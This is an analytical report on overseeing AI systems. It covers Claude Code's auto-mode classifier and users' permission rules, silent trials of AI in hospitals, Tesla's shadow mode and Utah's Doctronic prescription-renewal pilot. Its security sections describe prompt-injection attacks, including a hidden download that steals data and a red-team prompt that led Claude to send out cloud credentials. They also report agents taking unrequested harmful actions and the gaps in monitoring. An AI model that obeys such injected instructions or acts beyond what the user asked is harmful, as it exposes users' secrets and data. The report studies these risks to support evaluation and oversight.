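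The less flattering explanation is that people got tired of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which give nearly the same access because a Python script can run any other command. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent nearly unlimited access. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

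The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so has less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. About 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with autonomy from the start.

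These figures can't settle the matter because they don't show whether experienced users catch more harmful actions than new ones. But the rules people write look more like a sign of eroding oversight than of earned trust. A user who had learned which commands were safe could allow just those commands, whereas a rule that allows all Python scripts covers one that wipes a database as well as one that renames a file. Anthropic concedes that watching for trouble is fallible because it requires users with the expertise and attention to notice when an agent goes off course.

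Claude Code normally asks for confirmation before running a command that would delete the user's home directory, even when other checks are switched off. Anthropic now lets users disable that prompt too, through a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

### Does automated review prevent more harm?

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be compared with how people actually use approval prompts, not with careful review. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested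 in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how often each mode triggers a flag. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions over the same amount of use. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also raised flags, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally harmful.

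Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. People working on live databases may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier, which would make manual mode look worse. Many manual-mode sessions probably included commands that no person reviewed, because an allow rule had already approved them.

Grading by a model may also favour auto mode. The classifier's typical mistake is to infer consent that the user did not give. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will record the resulting harm as requested by the user and not count it. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product, and its article does not report the number of sessions or any human check of the grades. The gap is consistent with the company's experiment on 1,053 paid testers, but on its own it is weak evidence that auto mode causes less harm.

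A test by Sharma and colleagues, from outside the company, gave a less favourable result. When actions were weighted by harm, auto mode would have permitted about 30% of those the tasks didn't need, compared with 8–13% for four research systems. Without the weighting, the figure for auto mode was 54%, so it was stricter with more harmful actions. The share of tasks completed fell by 3.4 percentage points with auto mode on, a smaller loss than with most of the research systems, which ranged from nothing to 46 points.

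The test is somewhat unfair to auto mode, which Anthropic built mainly for coding and designed to stop dangerous actions rather than merely unnecessary ones. The researchers also couldn't query the classifier directly, so they had to put each proposed action into the agent's background instructions. Sharma helped create one of the rival systems. Still, auto mode would have permitted every action needed for 74 of 581 planted attacks, so the gap isn't only due to auto mode allowing unnecessary but harmless actions.

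The coding tool Cursor has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier is stricter when the stakes are higher. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it can open files in the project, for instance to see what a script would do before the agent runs it. This gives it more information but also exposes it to any hostile text in those files.

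Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. The developers tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from staff sessions and on invented dangerous cases. They also ran cases more than once to find inconsistent decisions. They don't report how many dangerous actions it missed, so the low rate of interruptions could mean either that the classifier is accurate or that it lets too many dangerous actions through.

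Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

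Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package with instructions for the agent to download some files before running a test. The download tool steals data, but the command to run it looks routine.

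Willison prefers containment, which denies agents access to data or tools that could do harm. One of Anthropic's security exercises supports him. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt containing a buried request to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a classifier that checks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have stopped the theft. It has since added a rule that auto mode's classifier must never approve sending secrets outside, but the rule works only when the classifier correctly identifies what a command would do.

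## Running the system silently beside people

Limits on an agent's permissions reduce the harm it can do, but they don't show how often it would make a wrong decision. An organisation can start to measure that by running the system in shadow mode, which hospitals usually call a silent trial.

Suppose a company wants its imaginary customer-service agent to start approving refunds. It could proceed like this:

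1. Freeze the version. Engineers keep the model, its instructions and its settings the same throughout. If they change any of them, the count starts again.
2. Feed it live inputs. The agent gets each refund request when staff do, with the information they have at that moment and nothing that arrives later.
3. Hide its output. Staff decide without seeing the agent's answer, which might sway them.
4. Log disagreements. Software stores both decisions and marks the cases where they differ. The company must first decide what counts as a difference, such as whether $38 instead of $40 does.
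5. Have experts judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agent.
6. Apply exit criteria that the company wrote down before the trial, such as an error rate of no more than 3%. If managers choose the figure afterwards, they can choose one that the agent has already met.

Hiding the source of each answer takes some care, because experts may recognise a machine's style. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes one solution. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits and saw a plain list of diagnoses and orders for each. The list came from one of two AI models or from the clinicians who had treated the patient. The reviewers marked what they disagreed with and what was missing. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* describes another method, used at a hospital in Riyadh.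 When ChatGPT and the emergency doctor disagreed about how urgent a case was, a consultant assessed the patient's information without seeing either decision.

The length of the trial depends on how often the outcome occurs and how far ahead the system predicts, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. If a system predicts deaths within six months, for example, nobody can fully score its last prediction until six months later.

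A silent trial can also reveal practical faults, such as slow responses or data in a format the system can't read. *Artificial intelligence in context*, a commentary introducing an international consortium on such trials, adds that hospitals can use them to set alert thresholds and check whether the system is fair to local groups of patients. But a silent trial can't show how people will respond to the system. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that these trials can't show whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload, since the pathologists never see its output.

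### Tesla's customer fleet

Tesla has used shadow mode on a much larger scale than any hospital. It described the method in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018. Self-driving features ran on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars without controlling them. Tesla compared the features' decisions with those of its Autopilot driver-assistance system and with what drivers did. The company said this let it use "billions of miles" of real driving data.

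Tesla did no autonomous test driving on California's public roads in the year the letter covered, so it reported no disengagements (moments when a car leaves autonomous mode). The state's disengagement figures therefore did not show how well Tesla's software drove.

By April 2019 Tesla was collecting data from 425,000 cars, according to Axios' *How to train a self-driving car*. The company said it could test many millions of miles a day in shadow mode, far more than rivals that relied on safety drivers. Pauly, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, wrote in 2019 that self-driving cars might need hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles of ordinary road testing to demonstrate their reliability. He saw shadow mode as a way to discover rare situations that engineers hadn't thought of.

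Outsiders have disputed how much Tesla's cars record, and these accounts don't settle it. They give the number of cars and miles, but not how much of each trip a car saves, which disagreements it sends back, or how many of those an engineer examines. A billion miles of full camera recordings would be far more useful than a billion miles of brief summaries with an occasional video clip. Axios also reported that it was unclear whether the fleet's data were better for training than those from more deliberate tests, and that several experts wanted an independent assessment of each company's safety claims.

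### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals have a good reason to test software silently on their own patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several outside evaluations, including one in 2021, then found it poor at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't.

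Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new model sent alerts to staff while the old one kept scoring the same patients silently. In pairs of patients where only one developed sepsis, the new model gave that patient the higher score 82–92% of the time, depending on the health system. The old model did so 65–84% of the time, and random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

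The comparison between the two models wasn't quite fair. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert from the new model could prompt staff to take those steps and so help make its prediction come true, which the silent model couldn't do. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

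The results also show why each hospital needs its own trial. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while another could set it at 37. At those settings, only 13–26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with false alarms.

A trial in Manchester used shadow mode to choose a system's settings before anyone relied on it. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system silently on 13,802 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested in June and July 2024. The system can detect 124 findings, and the hospitals wanted to know which ones should move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist.

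The silent period was too short to find out which of these patients had cancer. The researchers therefore also ran the system on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, and compared three settings:

| Findings that give an X-ray priority | Share of known cancers prioritised | Share of ordinary referrals prioritised |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
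| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

A group of radiologists, radiographers and respiratory physicians chose the 32 findings. Using them to set priority would have left 53 of the 1,282 cancers in the ordinary queue. Bramley and colleagues estimate that 99.95% of the X-rays without priority would be free of detectable lung cancer, but they assumed that only 1% of referrals had such a cancer, so the figure would have been 99% even if the system had picked X-rays at random. The group chose the findings with the help of the same X-rays that the researchers used to measure performance, so a fresh set of patients would be a fairer test.

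In some silent trials, a system has done worse on live cases than on stored ones. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. It was already weak on stored data, where 65% of the time it ranked a patient who missed an appointment above one who attended. Over a 13-month silent trial with 5,882 appointments, that figure fell to 61%, partly because the hospital's records had changed. The model relied most on the stated reason for the appointment, and during the trial, staff left that field blank much less often than when the engineers collected the training data.

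*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a similar decline for a system that looks for treatment side effects in clinical notes. The system ran silently for three months in 2025 and processed 884 notes. Its severity grades matched human review in only 62% of the notes.

### What would have happened next

Missed appointments suit shadow mode well because the patient either turns up or doesn't, and nobody has acted on the prediction. The same is true of the length of a hospital stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested a model on 1,052 admissions, hiding its predictions from clinicians and comparing them with how long patients stayed.

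A system that chooses actions is much harder to score. Suppose a driver slows down behind a cyclist, while the software in shadow mode would have kept going. The cyclist then swerves around a pothole, and nothing happens because the driver has left enough room. The log shows that the software would have acted differently, but not whether it would have hit the cyclist, detected the swerve in time or passed before the cyclist reached the pothole, because everything recorded after that point follows from the driver's choice.

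Shadow mode can also hide small errors that add up. For example, a steering fault could move a car 5 cm towards the kerb every second. In shadow mode the driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so each comparison starts from a good position and shows only a tiny difference. If the software were driving and nothing corrected the fault, the car would be a metre off course after 20 seconds.

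Conversations have the same problem. If the customer-service agent would have asked a different first question than the employee did, the customer's reply doesn't fit the agent's question. The company can still compare the agent's next step with the employee's at each point, but it can't observe how the agent would have handled the whole conversation. Shadow mode therefore gives better evidence about single decisions, such as whether to approve a refund, than about long tasks.

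Simulation can supply some of the missing outcomes. Engineers reconstruct the scene up to the disagreement, let the software act, and calculate what follows. The result depends on their assumptions about how other people would behave. In the simplest version, everyone else repeats their recorded movements, so a driver behind may hit the simulated car when a real driver would have braked. A more realistic simulation needs models of how people react, and those models can be wrong.

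Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested two driver models from a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping. The models are meant to represent a "competent and careful" driver, so regulators can judge which crashes a person could have prevented. The researchers reconstructed 38 real near-crashes where a slower car had cut in ahead, and put each model in place of the human driver.

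The first model braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 38 cases and crashed in three of them. In another four it never responded. The second model braked earlier than the real driver in 28 cases and never crashed. A self-driving car could therefore look safer or more dangerous than a careful human, depending on which model regulators used. The cases were also fairly simple. For example, the researchers had excluded those in which the driver steered away, because the models can only brake.

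For medicine, *AI as an intervention* recommends using a statistical method called off-policy evaluation alongside silent trials. Analysts search past records for patients whose doctors chose what the system would have chosen, and use their outcomes to estimate the effect of following its advice. The method assumes the records include every important reason for the doctors' choices. If doctors avoided giving a drug to patients who looked frail but didn't record the frailty, the drug will seem safer than it is. The method also can't evaluate a treatment that no doctor in the records chose.

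### Errors that people and the system share

A silent trial usually treats the human decision as the standard, but people make mistakes. When Tesla's software would have braked and the driver didn't, the braking may have been unnecessary or the driver may have missed a hazard. Even an outcome in a medical record can depend on someone's judgment. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting kidneys swollen by a blockage. The researchers counted a case as positive if the patient had surgery, but acknowledge that whether a patient has surgery depends partly on the patient's preferences, the surgeon's judgment and the guidelines in force.

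Experts can settle many disagreements, but a trial that reviews only disagreements will miss cases where the person and the system made the same mistake. In the Riyadh study, the consultant reviewed only disputed cases. If ChatGPT and the emergency doctor both underestimated how ill a patient was, the study would have counted that as agreement.

The Manchester trial had a related gap. Bramley and colleagues left out cancers if the original X-ray report had described no abnormality, reasoning that moving those X-rays up the queue wouldn't have changed the patients' care. This is reasonable for a system that only reorders a queue, but it means the 95.9% figure applies only to cancers where the original report had described an abnormality.

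A system is especially likely to make the same mistakes as the people it is compared with if it learned from them. If staff have wrongly refused refunds on sale items for years, an agent trained on their decisions will probably refuse them too.

The solution is to also check some of the cases where the agent and staff agree. Suppose the company runs its agent silently on 5,000 refund requests. The agent and staff disagree on 200, and experts find that the agent was wrong in 120 of those. That is 2.4% of all requests, which is within the company's 3% limit.

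The experts then check a random 300 of the 4,800 agreements and find three in which both the agent and the employee were wrong. If 1% of all the agreements are like this, there are about 48 shared errors:

| Cases | Number | How many the experts checked | Agent's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 200 | All | 120 |
| Agreements | 4,800 | 300 | About 48 (estimated from 3) |
| Total | 5,000 | 500 | About 168, or 3.4% |

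The agent now fails the test, but three errors are too few for a precise estimate. The true number of shared errors could plausibly be from about 10 to 140, which would put the agent's error rate between 2.6% and 5.2%. Since that range includes the 3% limit, the company should check more agreements before deciding.

Shared errors matter less if the company only wants to know whether the agent is better than its staff. Suppose staff were right in the 120 disagreements that the agent got wrong, and wrong in the other 80. The agent then made 40 more errors than staff did, however many errors they shared, because each shared error adds one to both totals. But the company would still have to check cases where the agent and staff agreed to find out how many customers would get a wrong decision.

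Experts should receive the agreements and disagreements mixed together, without labels, because someone who knows that a case is an agreement may check it less carefully. Even then, the experts may share blind spots, so it helps to compare some of their judgments with later events, such as a successful appeal by a customer.

### Doctronic's 500 urgent-care cases

Before its prescription pilot in Utah, Doctronic compared its AI system with clinicians on a different task. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits from March 2025. Each patient first had a text conversation with the AI, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans aligned in 99.2%.

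The clinicians received the AI's note before seeing the patient, so this was not a shadow-mode trial. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that the note may have pulled the clinicians towards the AI's conclusions. One example that suggests how involved a patient with a sore throat, which the AI thought was most likely viral. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had strep throat, a bacterial infection, and diagnosed that instead. But for the treatment plan, the clinician wrote "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient", apparently referring to the AI's note. The researchers counted the clinician's plan as aligned with the AI's.

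The scoring method also made agreement easier to reach. The language model GPT-4 compared the notes and classified the plans as compatible or not. An AI plan that covers several possible diagnoses, with a treatment for each if tests confirm it, is likely to be compatible with whatever the clinician chose. When GPT-4 scored how similar a clinician's impression of the case would be after reading each note, the average was only 6.1 out of 10.

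A physician reviewed the 97 cases in which GPT-4 had judged the AI's and the clinician's top diagnoses to be different. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in nine. In 36, the diagnoses were the same but worded differently, and in the other 17 the physician couldn't tell which note was better. The physician could also tell which notes came from the AI because their style was consistent. The cases in which GPT-4 had found matching diagnoses didn't get the same full review, so errors shared by the AI and the clinician could have gone unnoticed. Everyone who wrote the study owns shares in Doctronic, but they state that their findings show agreement, not accuracy.

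Doctronic nevertheless used the study to support its application to renew prescriptions. Its proposal in the Utah Department of Commerce's agreement cites the 81% and 99.2% figures and concludes that the AI's clinical decisions are comparable to those of human providers. The summary in the proposal doesn't mention that clinicians had seen the AI's notes first.

The urgent-care study would be weak evidence about renewals even if it had no flaws. The patients' median age was 39, and their most common conditions were sinusitis, flu and bronchitis. The main task was to diagnose them and suggest a treatment. In a renewal, the patient usually already has a diagnosis and a drug, and the system has to notice if something has changed. A system that is very good at recognising sinusitis could still fail to ask a renewal patient about a recent blood test.

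A more relevant test would have been to run the system silently on renewal requests that clinicians were already handling, then have physicians check the cases where the system and the clinicians disagreed and a sample of those where they agreed. The agreement with Utah instead starts with the system handling real renewals, which are reviewed before they are issued.

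## Letting the system act while a person reviews its work

In January 2026, Doctronic's AI system began renewing prescriptions for patients in Utah, with a physician checking each renewal before it went to a pharmacy. The state has published the contract, a summary of the early results and some of its correspondence with critics, so outsiders can follow this case in unusual detail.

### One request, from identity check to pharmacy

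Suppose a patient is running out of amlodipine, a common blood-pressure tablet. The contract, which the Utah Department of Commerce published, sets out these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and acknowledges a notice that they are dealing with AI and can complain to the state. From here on, they can ask for a physician at any point.
2. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
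3. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. If it can't, it turns the request down and offers an email address for technical support.
4. The system looks the patient up in Surescripts, the national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
5. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
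6. The AI either approves the renewal or escalates the case, which means passing it to a physician. It must escalate if the answers conflict, the case is complex or the patient may have a complication.
7. In the first phase, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every approved renewal before it goes out.
8. The pharmacist receives the renewal with a notice that it came from an AI system, and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

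After the first phase, physicians check renewals later or not at all, so the pharmacist is the only professional who sees every renewal before the patient takes the drug. The contract requires Doctronic to tell the pharmacist that the renewal came from AI, but doesn't require it to pass on the patient's answers.

Doctronic doesn't alert the doctor who originally prescribed a drug when it is renewed, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Co-founder Matt Pavelle says the company relies on patients to tell their doctors, but sends the renewal to Surescripts, where connected record systems can access it. The doctor most likely to know why a drug should stop may therefore learn of the renewal only if the patient mentions it or someone looks it up.

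### The phases and how they changed

The contract requires advance review for the first 250 patients, review afterwards for the next 1,000, and then monthly review of 5–10% of renewals. In the last phase, Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

Some press reports describe the phases differently. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the contract requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

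The state has since amended the contract in a way that resembles the January report. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, the heart drug discussed earlier.

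The amendment partly fixes a flaw in the original rule, which could have let the system leave prior review with almost no experience of some kinds of drug. If the groups match the nine or so classes in the contract's drug list, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. But a group can still reach 250 prescriptions without including its most dangerous drugs. For example, apixaban and rivaroxaban share a class with aspirin, so aspirin renewals could make up much of that group's 250.

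The contract also requires Doctronic to report benchmarks for how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but it doesn't set required rates for any of them. It doesn't set a deadline for retrospective review either, so a physician could find a mistake in a 30-day renewal after five weeks, when the patient has probably taken every tablet.

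In July 2026, the pilot was still in its first phase and the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The 12-month contract ended in October. According to the office's FAQ in late October, any extension was the office's decision. The FAQ did not report that any group of medicines had reached the second phase.

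### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The figures come from Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. For every 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
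|---|---|
| **The AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| The first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but a second found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found it appropriate | 22 |
| **The AI escalated the case** | **280** |
| The physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| The physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first ones accepted, and had objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations.

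The state and the company view the 87 overcautious escalations differently. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the state welcomes caution in a new system and says the office isn't "rushing" to reduce it. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Some tuning would help patients, since a needless escalation can delay a drug they need. But a system that escalates less will probably also approve some of the 193 cases that physicians wanted to see, and the results so far come only from the more cautious version.

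An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. In that time, neither the company nor the public reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases where its system and physicians disagreed, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

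This is reassuring about the pilot as a whole, but less so about the AI. With a physician checking every renewal, a low number of incidents could mean either that the AI made few dangerous mistakes or that the physicians stopped them.

### What agreement cannot show

An agreement rate combines the AI's error rate with the reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers never object to a correct renewal, the relationship is simple:

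Agreement rate = 1 − (AI's error rate × catch rate)

The published 91% agreement could mean that the AI was wrong 9% of the time and reviewers caught every error, or that it was wrong 18% of the time and they caught half. The figure could also understate the AI's accuracy, because some of the physicians' requests for more information may have been unnecessary.

Two features of the pilot could raise the agreement rate. The reviewers work for Doctronic, whose product gains more autonomy when they agree with its recommendations. They also see the AI's recommendation before they decide, as the clinicians did in Doctronic's urgent-care study. Neither feature proves that the physicians were careless, and they queried 9% of the renewals.

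A more basic problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient's kidney function fell sharply during a hospital stay last month, but the patient doesn't mention it and Surescripts shows no change in prescriptions. The AI approves the renewal, the physician sees nothing wrong, and the case counts as an agreement.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts that this could happen. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full medical record may contain but a pharmacy record doesn't, including blood tests, new diagnoses, reactions to a single dose and hospital discharge notes. But it points out that much ordinary prescribing happens without a full record. For example, a Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber.

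The comparison is partly fair. The office concedes that emergency doctors and pharmacists have other information, such as a physical examination or a conversation with someone they know, and that a patient's history matters most in long-term treatment, the kind Doctronic renews.

The office considered requiring patients to either give access to their medical record or attend a free video appointment before renewal. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two and record the reasons of those who refuse. The office argued that a strict requirement would add only modest safety, that several ordinary ways of renewing a prescription rely on similar information, and that the pilot would produce valuable data. It expected only a modest gain because the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. But the office weakened this argument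 in the same memorandum by sensibly proposing that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before it renews apixaban or rivaroxaban, and a recent blood test before it renews chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure.

Agreement rates also don't measure what happened to patients afterwards. The office left most measures of outcomes and benefits to later phases. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians, students and specialists, argues that agreement rates alone can't show that the system is safe to work independently. It wants an evaluation to count missed clinical problems, medication errors, and wrongful approvals and refusals, and to check whether some groups of patients fare worse than others.

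Physicians don't always agree with each other, which is a good reply to those who find 91% too low. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. If so, demanding 100% would be unreasonable. But the slides give no figures, and two physicians who read the same AI-gathered history can both miss what it leaves out. The state has started an independent evaluation and plans to validate the reported data, which could settle some of these questions if the evaluators look beyond the AI's own notes.

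### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgment and complained that it had learned of the programme only after launch. ABC News reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was checking every renewal. It described the board's role as advisory and invited the board to examine the data. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, which also discusses new proposals.

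The physician's check was a reasonable ground for letting the first phase continue, but it can't justify the later phases, in which renewals will go out before a physician sees them or without a physician seeing them at all. For those phases, the state relies on its promise that the system must first demonstrate consistent safety, but the contract doesn't define consistent safety.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board. It warned that reviewers under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the AI recommends, and that there is little independent evidence about such systems in real prescribing. It asked for records showing when clinicians override the AI. The pilot meets part of that request, since Doctronic must log the system's decisions and report agreement rates every month. But a log of overrides can't show how carefully a physician read the cases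 they approved.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, is more sympathetic to the experiment. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) argues that the problems behind it are real. Many patients struggle to see a physician, renewals add unpaid work to physicians' already heavy load, and many long-term prescriptions hardly change. Her main worries are who pays when the AI injures someone and whether a narrow approval will turn into a broad one.

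She had good reason to worry about liability. In May, the office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office's memorandum proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The office now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or cover the risk themselves. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Mello notes in the same article that courts have not yet worked out how liability applies.

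Patients can still sue, but professional discipline is weaker than the state suggests in its FAQ, where it describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched". Under the contract, the licensing division agrees not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. That waiver will matter more once renewals start going out under a physician's name without prior review.

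Some evidence already supports Mello's second worry, often called scope creep. Utah has approved two more renewal pilots, by Legion Health and August AI. It has also authorised Nolla Health to start treatment, not just continue it, by diagnosing mild acne and prescribing creams. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) covered a new authorisation in October.

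The state replies that each agreement covers one company and a defined set of tasks, and that the state requires more evidence as the possible harm grows. The newer agreements do contain stricter terms. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania or pregnancy. Mello herself considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low risk, and the state lists her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

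Public Citizen also cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* article in which Sara Gerke and colleagues argue that monitoring treatment, adjusting doses and reassessing patients are core medical work that belongs with licensed professionals. The state responds that the AI can't change a dose and must escalate complicated cases. That answers only part of the objection, since renewing a drug unchanged can also be an error. For blood thinners, the state has also proposed set questions about bleeding and a physician's visit at about 90 days.

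Gerke and Mello are also among the scholars who argue that an autonomous prescribing system is probably a medical device, which the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate. Doctronic's executives see their system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), another version of the ABC News story, reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. That lets the pilot continue, but it doesn't establish that the system is safe or outside the law on devices.

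### Choices for any such scheme

An organisation that copies Utah's approach has to decide who reviews the work. Its own staff know the system and can start at once, but they have a stake in the result. Outside reviewers cost more and may take longer to learn the task. As a workable compromise, staff can review every case and outsiders can re-review a random sample, including cases where staff agreed with the system. The outsiders should report to whoever decides whether the system gets more autonomy, not to the team that built it.

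Reviewers can also judge a case before they see the system's answer. In the renewal pilot, a physician would read the patient's answers and pharmacy record, decide whether to renew, and then see the AI's recommendation. Approved and escalated cases would have to arrive in one queue, because separate queues would reveal the AI's answer. If this takes too long for every case, the organisation can do it for a random fifth. If reviewers agreed with the system in 91% of ordinary cases and 84% of blind ones, the seven-point gap would estimate how much seeing the system's answer sways them. Blind review doesn't help when the AI has failed to ask an important question, so someone should also contact some patients or check their full records.

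How the organisation settles disagreements between reviewers can change the result as much as the AI's performance does. Suppose each of two physicians misses 20% of unsafe renewals, and their mistakes are independent. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician accepts it, 36% of unsafe renewals will pass (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). If both must accept it, only 4% will (0.2 × 0.2). The stricter rule also blocks more safe renewals, so it makes most sense for drugs that can do serious harm.

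Utah requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage of its newer pilots for diagnosis and treatment. Before such a pilot can apply for retrospective review, the AI must have agreed with the physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and must not have missed any condition that requires it to stop. Doctronic's renewals would fail a 95% test if only the first physician's verdict counted, but would pass if agreement with either physician was enough. An organisation should therefore decide how to count agreement before it sees the results.

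The last choice is who can stop the programme. Patients and pharmacists in Utah can halt a single renewal. The office and Doctronic can each end the whole agreement at any time, for any reason, but the Medical Licensing Board can only advise. The office must both protect the public and foster innovation, which may make it slow to end a pilot it helped to design. In the newer pilots for diagnosis and treatment, a severe injury or critical failure triggers an immediate return to full physician review, so patients don't have to wait for officials to decide whether to continue the programme.

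## Why supervisors miss errors

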